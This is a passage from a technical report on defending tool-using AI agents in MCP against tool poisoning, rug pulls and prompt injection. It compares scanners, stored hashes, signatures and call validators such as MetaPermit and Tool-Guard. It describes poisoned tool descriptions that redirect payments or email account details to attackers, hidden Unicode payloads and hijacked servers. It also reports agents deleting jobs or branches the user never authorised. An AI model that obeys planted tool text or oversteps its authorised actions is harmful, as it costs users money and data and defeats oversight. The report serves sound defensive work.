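The simplest check is to reject any definition with fields outside an allowed list, which might include the name, description, input schema and annotations. An unexpected field could contain unreviewed text that the model might read. The application can also require the input schema to disallow unlisted arguments, as the schema for `send_payment` does, so that a call can't carry data in an argument the user never saw.

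Strict naming rules stopped one attack in Shaikh and Montaruli's trials, in which the attacker had put extra text into the tool's name. Amazon's cloud service rejected the name as invalid in seven of the frameworks, and AG2 rejected it with its own name check.

Checks on form do little to stop attacks in a tool's description, because any text is valid there. *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel et al., 2025) found that agents blocked 39.5% of description-based attacks with schema validation alone and 41.2% without it.

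### Scanning the text

A scanner searches tool descriptions for patterns that are common in attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli built one with three checks and ran it on the 95 descriptions in their 45 attack scenarios and on 125 harmless descriptions from ten MCP servers. They counted a scenario as rejected if the scanner flagged any of its descriptions.

| Check | Attack scenarios rejected (of 45) | Harmless descriptions flagged (of 125) |
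|---|---|---|
| Instructions, such as a command followed by a tool's name | 20 | 6 |
| Encoded text | 0 | 1 |
| More than 500 characters | 2 | 3 |
| Any of the three | 20 (44.4%) | 9 (7.2%) |

The search for instructions accounted for every rejection, and the other two checks only added false alarms. Some of the 25 scenarios that passed had malicious text outside the description, such as in a tool's result, where a scan of descriptions can't find it. The rest used wording that the patterns didn't cover, including text in other languages.

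Six of the nine false alarms were for descriptions that named another tool on the same server, for example to tell the model to use `read_text_file` instead. Good documentation often does this because it's the clearest way to distinguish overlapping tools. A scanner that ignored such references would leave three false alarms, but it would miss a malicious server that steers the agent from one of its own tools to another. About half of the successful attacks in the trials ended in a call to one of the malicious server's own tools. It makes more sense to treat a reference within the same server as a minor warning and a reference to another supplier's tool as a serious one.

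Length limits on descriptions may help more than the scanner test suggests. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Subverting Tool Arguments*, report that OpenAI rejects descriptions of more than 1,024 characters. When they limited the length of one published attack's descriptions, its success rate fell from 81.2% to 31%. A limit of 500 characters is probably too strict, though, because the description of `send_payment` already has about 470 and one more useful sentence would push it over.

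Neither patterns nor length limits are enough against a careful attacker. Dai and colleagues found that natural-sounding poisoned descriptions can pass current filters.

### How many alarms would be false?

A scanner that flags 7.2% of harmless descriptions may sound tolerable, but most descriptions are harmless, so most of its alarms can be false. As an illustration, suppose a marketplace scans 1,000 definitions, of which 10 are poisoned, and the scanner performs as it did in the test:

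| | Poisoned | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | about 4 | about 71 | about 75 |
| Passed | about 6 | about 919 | about 925 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The marketplace's staff would have to read about 75 definitions to find four poisoned ones, and six other poisoned ones would get through. These figures are approximate because the 44.4% is a rate for whole scenarios, and some scenarios contain several descriptions.

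The result also depends heavily on how common poisoning is. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier survey that found poisoning on 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers. If 55 of the 1,000 definitions were poisoned, the scanner would catch about 24 and raise about 68 false alarms, so roughly a quarter of its alarms would be real. It would miss 31 poisoned definitions instead of six.

On these numbers, automatic rejection would shut out far more honest suppliers than dishonest ones, so the scanner is more useful for deciding which definitions a person should read first. Marketplaces are a good place for this review because one review can protect every user, but few seem to review anything. OX Security, which sells software-security products, submitted a malicious server to 11 MCP marketplaces, and nine accepted it without review. Only GitHub's managed registry blocked it.

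### Review by a second model

A language model can review a description for meaning, so it may catch a suspicious request that contains no suspicious phrase. Jamshidi and colleagues tested this kind of review along with signed definitions and a rule-based filter that operates while the agent runs. They built six tools for office tasks such as searching documents and sending company email. For each tool, they wrote a harmless description and a poisoned one that differed only by subtle additions. They tested GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.5 with eight styles of prompt, in more than 1,800 runs.

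| Defence | Attacks blocked | Harmless calls blocked | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 41.2% | 6.5% | 4.83 s |
| Signed definitions | 47.0% | 8.2% | 5.07 s |
| Rule-based filter | 51.5% | 12.9% | 5.47 s |
| Review by a second model | 63.6% | 18.8% | 5.87 s |
| All three | 72.2% | 21.6% | 6.45 s |

Model review helped more than the other two defences, but it nearly tripled the share of harmless calls that the system blocked. That share may be even higher, because another table in the same paper puts it at 28.2%. With all three defences on, more than one attack in four still got through. So many false refusals would also make an office assistant annoying to use.

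The reviewer in this test may also have had information that a registration check lacks. The formula for its decision includes the user's prompt and the tool that the agent has chosen, and neither exists when a user adds a tool. However, the paper also says in one place that the reviewer vets descriptions before they reach the agent. A reviewer that has only the description would probably do worse, because a request for employee details is easier to recognise as suspicious when the reviewer knows that the user only asked for a project document.

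False alarms are hard to avoid because honest descriptions often resemble the subtle attacks. An email tool's description, for example, might legitimately mention the user's contacts. Jamshidi and colleagues also collected 420 public descriptions and found that 24.5% contained at least one cue they considered risky, such as a reference to sensitive data or a vague promise of better accuracy. They recommend running the reviewer without blocking anything at first, so that the operator can measure its false alarms and adjust it.

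A reviewing model also has to read the attacker's text, which might mislead it as it would the agent. Jamshidi and colleagues used a reviewer of the same general type as the agent's model and acknowledge that it may have blind spots. A reviewer from another company might not share all of the agent's weaknesses, but they didn't test this.

### Invisible characters and the approval screen

Unicode, the standard for digital text, includes invisible characters. An application should remove them from a definition before any other check, so that the scanner, the user and the model all get the same text. This matters little for current models, since such hidden text never worked in Shaikh and Montaruli's trials. But removal takes almost no effort, and a future model might be easier to fool this way.

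Persian and several Indian languages need some of these invisible characters for correct spelling, and many emoji depend on them, so an application that deletes them all will damage some legitimate descriptions. It is better to allow them where the language needs them and warn the user about the rest, because a supplier has no obvious reason to put dozens of invisible characters into a short English description.

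The user can then read the definition and decide whether to approve it, provided the application shows all of it. Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, found that an approval screen can omit text that the model receives. An application can prevent this by building the screen from the exact text it will pass to the model, including the notes inside the input schema. It should also wrap long lines so that users don't have to scroll sideways, as they did in some of the applications that Huang and colleagues compared.

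That comparison is the main evidence on how finished applications handle poisoned definitions. Huang and colleagues listed 57 threats to MCP systems and gave tool poisoning a severity score of 46.5 out of 50. They then ran four types of tool poisoning attack against seven applications. All except Google's Gemini CLI used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so differences in the results should come mostly from the applications. They found that five of the seven lacked the text checks, and that security outcomes differed between applications using the same model.

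Huang and colleagues hardly varied the model, so their test can't establish their conclusion that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model. Shaikh and Montaruli varied both the model and the framework, and found that the model mattered far more. But most of their frameworks were bare libraries, which lack the warnings and approval screens that a finished application can add. Together, the two studies suggest that an application can make a real difference if its developers add checks, but that few developers have.

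An approval screen protects users only if they read it. Huang and colleagues warn of approval fatigue, in which users who see many requests approve them out of habit. Someone who connects three servers with 15 tools each would have to read 45 definitions before starting work. The application could reduce this burden by showing flagged definitions first and asking again only when something has changed.

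### Duplicate names

An application can refuse to load a new tool that has the same name as one the user already has. Pydantic AI does this, and Shaikh and Montaruli suggest that other frameworks should do the same.

When two tools have the same name, the safest rule is to keep the one the user has already approved and hold back the new one. If the application rejects both, a malicious server can disable a legitimate tool by copying its name. If the application silently picks one, the order in which the servers connected may decide which tool the user gets. The name comparison should also ignore capitalization, since a user might not notice the difference between `getUser` and `getuser`.

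Refusing every tool whose name is already taken would inconvenience many honest suppliers, because short names such as `search` are common. The application could instead offer to load the new tool under a longer name, with a prefix taken from the application's own record of the server. The user would then know that there are two tools, and the new one couldn't pass for the original.

### Stored hashes

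To pin a definition, as Invariant Labs recommended, the application stores its **hash**, or fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 64-character hash for text of any length. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing even one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same SHA-256 hash as the first.

Here is how an application could use hashes to protect the `get_forecast` tool from a rug pull. The hashes are invented and shortened.

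| Day | Description that the server sends | Hash | What the application does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Return tomorrow's forecast for one city. | `5e1c…` | Asks the user, then stores the text and its hash |
| Tuesday | Return tomorrow's forecast for one city. | `5e1c…` | Loads the tool without asking |
| Friday | Return tomorrow's forecast for one town. | `b07a…` | Holds the tool back and shows the user the change |

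Friday's change is harmless, but the application would have reacted the same way if the change had added an instruction to forward the user's calendar. A hash shows that the text has changed but not why, so somebody still has to judge the new version. That is much easier if the application highlights the difference. To do so, it has to store its own copy of the old text as well as the hash.

In this example the hash covers only the description, but a real application should hash the whole definition. Shaikh and Montaruli propose hashing the description and the schema, but that would leave out the annotations, so a supplier could relabel a destructive tool as read-only without triggering a warning. The application also needs to put the fields in a fixed order before hashing them, or a server that sends the same fields in a different order would trigger a warning.

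The application should keep its stored hashes between sessions. Shaikh and Montaruli found that all twelve of their configurations request the list of tools at most once per session, so hashes discarded at the end of a session would never be compared with anything. A server that the user has already approved may also add a tool later. The new tool has no stored hash, so the application should ask the user to approve it, as with any other new tool, because its description could affect how the agent uses all the others.

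Of the registration checks, stored hashes give the most protection for the effort. They need no model and no cooperation from suppliers, and they catch every change to a definition after approval. They can't help with a definition that was malicious when the user approved it.

### Signed definitions and ETDI

A **digital signature** shows who issued a text. The supplier creates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. Software uses the private key and the hash of the definition to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the definition. If a hacker breaks into the weather company's server and rewrites the description of `get_forecast`, the old signature won't match the new text, and the hacker can't produce a valid one without the private key.

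Signatures and stored hashes protect against different things:

| Event | Stored hash | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| A hacker without the private key changes an approved definition | Detects it | Detects it |
| The supplier changes its own approved definition | Detects it | Accepts it |
| A stranger copies a well-known supplier's tool | Has nothing to compare | Detects it, if the application has the real supplier's key |
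| The supplier's definition was malicious from the start | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| The supplier changes the code but not the definition | Accepts it | Accepts it |

The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI) is a proposal to add both protections to MCP. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, set out the procedure:

1. The supplier publishes its public key. Applications might come with the key already installed, or get it from a trusted registry.
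2. The supplier signs the complete definition, which includes a version number and a list of the permissions that the tool needs. Any later change requires a new version and a new signature.
3. The application verifies the signature and rejects the tool if it is invalid. Depending on its policy, it may hide a tool without a signature, show a warning or block its use.
4. The application looks for a version that the user has already approved. If there is none, or if the new version number is higher, it asks the user to approve the tool.
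5. If the version number is the same, the application compares the hashes. A mismatch goes into the log as tampering, and the application asks the user whether to approve the new content.
6. If the version number is lower than the approved one, the application logs a warning and follows its policy for old versions.
7. After approval, the application stores the version number, the hash and the permissions.

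Step 5 is too lenient. ETDI requires a changed definition to have a new version number, so a change under the old number breaks the rule. The application should refuse the tool at that point, because a distracted user may well click "approve".

Bhatt and colleagues, who claim that ETDI prevents tool poisoning, use the term for a malicious tool that poses as a trusted one. In their example, an attacker copies a document scanner and its supplier's name, then steals every document that users scan. Signatures work well against this kind of impersonation, but they do nothing to stop a supplier that openly signs its own poisoned definition. This report uses "tool poisoning" in that second sense, which is more common.

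In their example of a rug pull, a wallpaper tool that the user has approved starts searching the user's documents and uploading some of them, while its name and version stay the same. Only the code has changed, so the definition's hash and signature remain valid and don't reveal the attack. ETDI allows a definition to include a hash of the tool's API contract, a formal description of the requests that the service behind the tool accepts. This second hash would reveal a change in those requests, but the wallpaper tool could copy files without any such change.

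Jamshidi and colleagues' results are weak evidence about how well signing works. Signing raised the share of tool poisoning attacks blocked only slightly, from 41.2% to 47.0%, as expected from a method that doesn't judge the text. But in a further test with all the defences on, the system blocked only 74% of rug pulls, whereas a working signature check should reject every definition changed without the private key. The paper doesn't explain the shortfall or give a separate result for signing against rug pulls.

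### When there is no clean version to compare

Hashes and version numbers help only if the user approved a harmless definition first. That may be unusual among malicious servers. OX Security analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine reported the results. The percentages for MCP servers don't all refer to the same group:

| Finding | Share | Which servers? |
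|---|---|---|
| Contained prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | Those that OX flagged |
| Ran code during installation or import | 16% | Those that OX flagged |
| Had an identifiable source owner | 70% | Not specified |
| Ran on the publisher's own infrastructure | 67% | Not specified |
| Were malicious in the first version that OX observed | 82% | Not specified |

The 82% presumably covers only the MCP servers that OX considered malicious, since it can't sensibly refer to all of them. If so, comparing versions could have exposed at most the other 18%. The figure includes every kind of malice, so the share for poisoned definitions alone may differ. OX may also have missed an earlier, clean version of some servers. Even so, this is a strong reason not to rely on change detection alone, and to put more effort into the first approval.

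When a server turns malicious later, the change may be in its code, as it was with `postmark-mcp`. After fifteen clean versions, its developer added one line that stole data, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. That line didn't require any change to the tool's definition. To catch it, a user would have needed to pin the package version and review the new code before updating.

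Fixing a server's version is difficult because most packages depend on dozens of others, whose versions can also change. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes a server that the security company Corelight had set to one exact release. Over five weeks, it ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, and 23 of its 69 packages changed version. The program that started the server did not use the project's list of approved hashes and downloaded the current versions each time it rebuilt the installation. Of the 35 MCP servers that Corelight reviewed, 23 had recommended installation methods that could fetch new code in this way.

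Corelight then froze five servers by installing each one once from a list of hashes and turning off updates. Over the next two weeks the company started them 457 times, and the installed packages always matched the original list. However, frozen code doesn't receive security fixes. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already out of date, including some that were important for security. Somebody therefore has to keep checking for known vulnerabilities and update the list. James Lagermann, who ran the tests, has his own servers checked every night.

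Users can freeze only the code that runs on their own computers. If a server runs on the publisher's infrastructure, users can store a hash of its definitions, but the publisher can still replace the code without users knowing.

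## What does strict contextual validation check before a tool call runs?

Strict contextual validation checks whether a proposed tool call fits the user's request and the task so far. The validator runs after the model writes the call and before any server receives it. In MCP, it belongs in the host application. Gaire and colleagues describe how the host intercepts each call and can require approval from the user or a policy.

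A validator can stop a bad call even when the tool's definition has passed every registration check, because it doesn't need to find the poisoned text.

### The questions to settle

1. Does the call fit the tool's input schema?
2. Does the tool serve the user's request?
3. Can each argument be traced to a legitimate source?
4. Are the effects within what the user authorised?
5. If any answer is unclear, should the application refuse the call or ask the user?

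Ordinary software can answer the first question, but answering the second requires some understanding of the task, because a tool can serve a request indirectly. For example, an agent asked to email Anna may first need to look up her address, but it has no reason to export the whole address book.

Argument grounding answers the third question. A legitimate source for one argument may be a bad source for another. An invoice, for example, is a good source for the amount due but a risky one for the account number. A value from a genuine tool result can also be wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told a coding agent to "cancel my job". The agent listed the jobs on a shared computer cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The job existed, but the agent had no evidence that it was the user's.

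The fourth question is how far the user's permission extends. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a program's code), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

An organisation may also want to limit what its users can authorise. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares an agent's behaviour with the purpose the organisation deployed it for. By that standard, a travel-planning agent should not pay a printing bill even if its user asks it to.

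### A payment to the wrong account

This example is constructed. The owner of a small business asks an agent to pay invoice N-2041 from Birch Printing, which is for 240 euros. The agent reads the invoice and looks up Birch Printing in the saved supplier list, which gives its account as `XX11EXAMPLE0000001`. (XX is not a real country code.) The agent is also connected to a currency converter, whose poisoned description gives a false account for supplier payments. The agent proposes this call:

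```json
{
  "name": "send_payment",
  "arguments": {
    "payee_account": "XX22EXAMPLE0000002",
    "amount_cents": 24000,
    "currency": "EUR",
    "invoice_number": "N-2041"
  }
}
```

| Check | What the validator finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | All four arguments are present and have the right form | Pass |
| Tool | The user asked to pay an invoice, and `send_payment` pays invoices | Pass |
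| Grounding of the amount and currency | 24,000 cents is the 240 euros in the request | Pass |
| Grounding of the invoice number | The number is in the request | Pass |
| Grounding of the account | The account is not in the request, the invoice or the supplier list | **Fail** |
| Effects | The user authorised a payment to Birch Printing, and nothing links this account to it | **Fail** |

The validator rejects the call and reports which argument failed, so the agent can retry with the saved account. Only one argument is wrong, as in the most effective MCPTox attacks, so the validator has to check each argument separately.

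Suppose the attacker sends a forged invoice that contains the false account. A validator that accepts any earlier result as a source would allow the payment, because the account appears in one. But the definition of `send_payment` names the supplier list as the only legitimate source, so a validator that enforces this rule would still block the call. If a tool comes from an untrusted provider, the application's developer should write such rules, since a malicious provider could name a source it controls.

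### What rules and models can guarantee

A fixed rule gives the same result for the same input, and no wording can create an exception to it. If every call goes through the validator, a rule that allows payments only to saved accounts guarantees that no other account receives money, but not that the user wanted the payment or that the saved list is correct. Fixed rules also need facts that software can compare, such as an amount or an invoice number, and a request to "pay the printers what we owe them" contains neither.

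A model can interpret such a request, but it can't guarantee the right answer or even a consistent one. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) had a model decide directly whether to allow 50 tool calls, 20 times each. The model gave the same verdict all 20 times for only 32% of the calls.

Many designs therefore use a model to interpret the request and fixed rules to enforce the result. CaMeL, proposed in 2025, separates task planning from the processing of untrusted data. It turns the plan into a program, and rules control where each piece of data may go. In Progent, another early design, a model writes a policy for each task and can later tighten it, but only the user can loosen it. Ma and colleagues cite published results for both designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain planted instructions. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with almost no successful attacks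 but used 2.8 times as many tokens. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%.

### Turning the request into a certificate

A company may give its agent permission to read, export and delete records because different tasks need each of these. A user who asks for a summary needs only the first. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, narrow the agent's permissions for each request with an **intent certificate**, a short-lived record of what the request allows. A gateway, which is software between the agent and its tools, creates the certificate and enforces it:

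1. The gateway takes the user's authenticated message. Attachments, web pages, tool results and the model's earlier replies may not add anything to the certificate.
2. Rules or a model turn the message into a certificate. For a request to summarise a week's records, it might allow reading and summarising, forbid creating, changing, deleting and exporting, and cover only records from 10 to 17 June. The paper's sample certificate expires after five minutes.
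3. The gateway hides every tool that the certificate doesn't allow.
4. When the model proposes a call, the gateway estimates the call's effect from the schema, from its own information about the tool or from a trial run that changes nothing.
5. The gateway compares the call and its estimated effect with the certificate.

For a certificate *C*, a tool *t*, arguments *x* and an estimated effect *ê*, the comparison is:

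Consistent(*C*, *t*, *x*, *ê*) = [Class(*t*) ⊆ *I*⁺] and [Class(*t*) ∩ *I*⁻ = ∅] and *B*ᵣ(*x*) and *B*ₑ(*ê*)

Class(*t*) is the set of things the tool does, such as reading or deleting. All of them must be in the allowed set *I*⁺ and none in the forbidden set *I*⁻. The call's arguments must also stay within the certificate's resource limits, *B*ᵣ, and the call's effect must stay within the certificate's effect limits, *B*ₑ. For example, a call fails if it uses 2350 when the user asked for a new entry of 23.50, or if it names `rec-124` when the user asked to delete record `rec-123`.

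The certificate can only remove permissions, so a bad one never gives the agent more access than the company already allowed. Some requests need more than one certificate. If the user asks the agent to find duplicate records and delete the one they approve, the first certificate allows only searching. The gateway issues a second certificate, which allows deletion, after the user chooses a record.

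For the Birch Printing invoice, a certificate might allow one payment of up to 24,000 cents. The user's message names the supplier but not its account, so the gateway would also have to look up the saved account and add it as a limit. Without that limit, the payment to the attacker would match the certificate.

For some tools, the gateway can't determine the limits of what a call might do. A tool that runs a stored workflow, for example, might do anything the workflow's author included. If a trial run doesn't reveal those limits, Zhu and Wang say the gateway must refuse the call or ask the user to clarify. They say it should not even save the call as a draft for later approval, because a draft takes up a reviewer's time and may mislead them into approving it. Their formal rules, however, forbid only immediate execution and would still permit a draft. The stricter version is safer because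 a reviewer would have little basis for approving an effect that the gateway could not determine.

### How well the certificates worked

Zhu and Wang first tested the gateway with certificates they had written themselves. Across 176 synthetic tasks, it hid every high-risk tool that a request didn't justify and accepted no call that went beyond its certificate. The gateway's own processing took under half a millisecond in 95% of measurements, so the comparison itself adds almost no delay.

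Certificates written by models were much less precise. When three open-weight models each interpreted 55 requests, they identified the right kind of action in 73% to 85% of cases, but the right resource limits in only 18% to 58%. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, also marked 86% of high-risk requests for immediate execution, so the gateway must be able to override the model.

The same three models then ran the whole process in 306 trials. No unsafe action ran in the 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, but none of the 108 legitimate tasks finished without review. A gateway that blocked everything would have matched both results. Of the legitimate tasks, 36 ended as drafts for a person to review, 67 failed because the model wrote a malformed call, four ended with a question to the user, and one used an unknown type of action.

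The gateway also accepted 40 unsafe calls as drafts. In 24 of them, the attack inflated an amount and the certificate set a weak limit or none. The other 16 were tool-poisoning cases in which a destructive action passed as creating a record. Zhu and Wang then applied stricter limits to the recorded trials, which removed all 40 unsafe drafts but also cut the legitimate drafts from 36 to 15. They wrote the stricter rules after studying these failures and didn't run the models again, so new attacks might still get through.

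It isn't clear how much the certificates contributed, because the researchers didn't run the models without them, and the underlying gateway, their earlier OpenPort system, already turns risky changes into drafts. The process was also slow, with the slowest 5% of trials taking at least 10 to 50 seconds, depending on the model.

### MetaPermit's five attributes

MetaPermit doesn't try to work out exactly what a request permits. For each proposed call, a model chooses values for five attributes:

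| Attribute | What the model judges | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| `intent_is_action` | Does the user want the agent to do something, or only to talk? | true, false |
| `intent_clarity` | Is the goal clear? | clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible |
| `intent_risk` | Could the action do irreversible harm or reveal private data? | high, low |
| `intent_tool_alignment` | Does the tool serve the goal? | direct, prerequisite, supporting, misaligned |
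| `intent_input_alignment` | Does the request justify the arguments? | aligned, misaligned |

A "prerequisite" tool is necessary for a later step, while a "supporting" tool is useful but not essential. Software then goes through nine fixed rules in order and applies the first that matches:

| Rule | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user doesn't want an action | Refuse |
| 2 | The goal is incomprehensible | Refuse |
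| 3 | The tool is misaligned | Refuse |
| 4 | The arguments are misaligned | Refuse |
| 5 | The goal is ambiguous and the risk is high | Refuse |
| 6 | The risk is high and the tool is only supporting | Refuse |
| 7 | The risk is low | Allow |
| 8 | The goal is clear and the tool is direct or a prerequisite | Allow |
| 9 | Anything else | Refuse |

In the Birch Printing example, the model should judge that the user wants an action, that the goal is clear, that the risk is high and that `send_payment` serves the goal directly. It should also judge that the arguments are misaligned because the account is not the saved one, so rule 4 blocks the call. If the call used the saved account, the arguments would be aligned and rule 8 would allow the payment.

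If the model crashes or gives an answer the software can't parse, the software fills in the most cautious values. It treats the goal as incomprehensible, the risk as high, and both the tool and the arguments as misaligned, so rule 2 refuses the call.

The agent receives the reason for each refusal. Ma and colleagues tested this on 70 attack cases in which MetaPermit had refused calls. The agent completed the user's task in 60% of cases when it received a reason, 53% when it learned only that the call had been denied, and 50% when it received no message.

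### How well MetaPermit worked

Ma and colleagues ran 7,545 attack cases with each of three models, using AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks. Each model served as both the agent and the judge of the attributes. Utility here is the share of the user's tasks the agent completed under attack.

| Model | Attack success rate, no defence | Attack success rate, MetaPermit | Utility, no defence | Utility, MetaPermit |
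|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 26.5% | 0.0% | 62.4% | 50.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 2.9% | 0.1% | 62.8% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.0% | 1.5% | 45.6% | 31.9% |

The 0.1% for MiniMax-M2.7 represents six cases, all false alarms in which the attacker's text appeared in the model's reasoning but the agent didn't act on it. The small Qwen3-8B did let some attacks through, so the method depends on how capable the judging model is.

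Utility fell most on the open-ended tasks. With Qwen3-235B, the share of shopping tasks completed fell from 45% to 9%, and the share of GitHub tasks from 69% to 19%. Some AgentDyn tasks require the agent to follow useful instructions from third parties. A model that treats the user's original message as the main authority may classify arguments from these instructions as unjustified.

The researchers also tested the judging model directly by giving it 95 malicious calls, along with injected text containing an explanation of the rules and a request for favourable values. MetaPermit allowed none of the calls. The injected text changed the risk value from high to low in 17% of cases, and rule 7 allows any low-risk call that the earlier rules haven't refused. In these tests, the checks on the tool and the arguments caught the calls before rule 7 applied.

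Retrieved content could influence the first two attributes, `intent_is_action` and `intent_clarity`, because the single prompt that produced all five values also contained the tool results. Ma and colleagues write that it can't, since these two attributes depend only on the user's request. In the test with malicious calls, `intent_is_action` became more permissive after the injected text in 2.1% of cases, and `intent_clarity` did in 1.1%. Those changes may have been due to chance, but a developer who wants to rule out this influence should have a separate model call judge the two attributes from the user's message alone.

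Fixed rules made the decisions somewhat more consistent. In the same test of repeated decisions, MetaPermit's verdict stayed the same for 42% of the calls, compared with 32% for the model deciding alone. The five values stayed the same for only 6%, so the rules kept much of the model's inconsistency, but not all of it, from changing the verdict. The paper gives no figures for MetaPermit's running time or token use. Each new call needs at least one extra request to a model, which could add substantially to both for an agent that makes many calls.

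### Why the validator should not read untrusted descriptions

All of MetaPermit's tests put the attack in a tool's result. The judging model also reads the description of the tool that the agent wants to call, and MetaPermit treats this description as trusted. MetaPermit would still have a good chance of stopping the payment in the example, because the judging model would read the bank's description of `send_payment`, not the poisoned description of the currency converter. But if the agent calls the weather tool whose supplier requires the user's home address for a street-level forecast, the tool's description would give the judging model a plausible reason to consider the address justified.

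If a validator reads the supplier's text, the words that misled the agent can mislead it too, and the second check then adds little. Several designs therefore withhold untrusted text from the validator. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, exclude tool descriptions from Tool-Guard's checks and credit this for the system's resistance to attacks adapted to it. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic's validator receives only the user's messages and the bare tool calls. Chrome has a similar check on its agent. According to Google, this check receives only metadata about the proposed action and no unfiltered web content. Google Cloud describes it as partly inspired by CaMeL.

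Anthropic's validator doesn't see tool results or the agent's own messages, which makes it harder to check where a call's arguments came from. For example, it can't tell whether the agent found a job's identifier in a real result or invented it. Anthropic accepts this limitation because most hostile text enters through tool results, and because the validator did worse on a test of overeager actions when it also saw the results and messages.

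Ordinary code can recover much of the lost information. It can search the supplier list for an account number and report only whether it found a match, so no model has to read the list. Hostile text can't change how an exact search works, but an attacker who can edit the list could still defeat the check.

A validator also needs to know what each tool does, but this information should come from someone other than the tool's supplier. The application's developer could write a short summary, or generate one from the tool's code, as TrustDesc does. Zhu and Wang's gateway keeps its own record of each tool's class and risk.

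### When the answer is unclear

Under strict validation, a call runs only if the validator can establish that it fits the context. If a value conflicts with a trusted source, as the attacker's account does, the validator should refuse the call. If a fact is missing and only the user can supply it, the application should ask the user. For example, Birch Printing might be a new supplier with no saved account.

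Asking the user to approve a call is a weak safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and researchers replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while Anthropic's automated validator blocked 89% of the same commands. After 50 or more prompts, the testers rejected about 5%. Anthropic was testing its own product, and people might take more care with their own files than with a test project. But users in real sessions also approve 97% of prompts.

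The wording of the question probably affects how users respond. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. An application could ask, "Birch Printing has no saved account. Which account should receive the 240 euros?" The user can't answer that by clicking "approve" out of habit. The application shouldn't prefill the agent's proposed account, since the user might accept it without checking.

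An agent may keep trying after a refusal, so the application needs a limit on refusals. Claude Code returns to asking the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, where a separate agent approves or denies actions in the user's place. After repeated denials, Codex stops working on the current request. OpenAI reports a timeout separately from a denial, because a slow validator is not evidence that the action is unsafe. Under strict validation, the call still shouldn't run after a timeout, but the agent can reasonably submit it again.

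## How well does checking calls against the user's request work in tests?

The best direct evidence comes from Tool-Guard, a validator that Shi, Wang and colleagues built to counter cross-tool poisoning and presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, Tool-Guard cut the attack success rate from 43.3% to 2.1%, and the agent still completed most of its legitimate tasks. But the tests used old models and only four attack goals, and the attacker's bank account number in the published example contains the word "EVIL", which could make the attack easier to detect.

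### How Tool-Guard works

A poisoned description stays in the model's context throughout the task, so the agent may well propose the same bad call again after it is refused. Tool-Guard therefore makes the agent plan again with some of the descriptions hidden. It doesn't need to identify the poisoned description, and unlike methods that trace influence inside the model, it works with models available only through an API.

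Tool-Guard keeps the tools in two groups, called Influenced and Others. At the start, Influenced is empty and every tool is in Others. Each step of the task then goes through this loop:

1. The agent's model plans the next call twice, once with only the Influenced descriptions in view and once with only the Others. Each time, it may answer that no tool is suitable.
2. Tool-Guard takes the call that results. If both rounds of planning produce one, it picks between them by a fixed rule or at random. If neither does, the task ends.
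3. A model checks the call in two ways. The alignment check asks whether the tool fits the user's request and the steps so far. The suspicion check is a form of argument grounding and asks whether the arguments come from the request or from earlier results.
4. If the call passes both checks, it runs, and its result becomes part of the context.
5. If the call fails either check, it doesn't run. Tool-Guard moves its tool to the Influenced group and goes back to step 1, with at most three attempts at the same call.

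As a formula, the validation rule is:

Validate(*u*, *m*, *a*) = Align(*u*, *τ*, *a*) and not Susp(*u*, *m*, *a*)

Here *u* is the user's request, *a* is the proposed call, *τ* is the list of calls that have already passed, with their arguments, and *m* is the whole context, including tool outputs. The published formula leaves out the "not", but the surrounding text makes clear that a suspicious call must fail.

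### The bank transfer, step by step

In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to transfer $5,000 from account A to account B. The agent has tools for verifying the user, transferring money, sending email and backing up account information. An attacker has poisoned the backup tool's description so that the agent emails him the account details before making the transfer. Tool-Guard should handle this as follows:

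| Round | Influenced | Others | Proposed call | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty | All four tools | Verify the user | Passes and runs |
| 2 | Empty | All four tools | Email the account details to the attacker | Fails, because the address is in neither the request nor a result |
| 3 | Email | Verification, transfer, backup | Transfer $5,000 from A to B | Passes and runs |

Tool-Guard moves the email tool, although the backup tool is the poisoned one. This still stops the attack because the attack works only if the model sees the poisoned text and the email tool together. In round 3, the model plans with the email tool alone and finds no use for it. It plans separately with the other three tools, where the poisoned description still contains the instruction to send an email, but none of those tools can send one. The agent can still email a receipt if the user later wants one, and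 it will write that call without reading the backup tool's description.

All the tools start in one group, so the separation has no effect until a check has failed. Only the validator can stop the first bad call.

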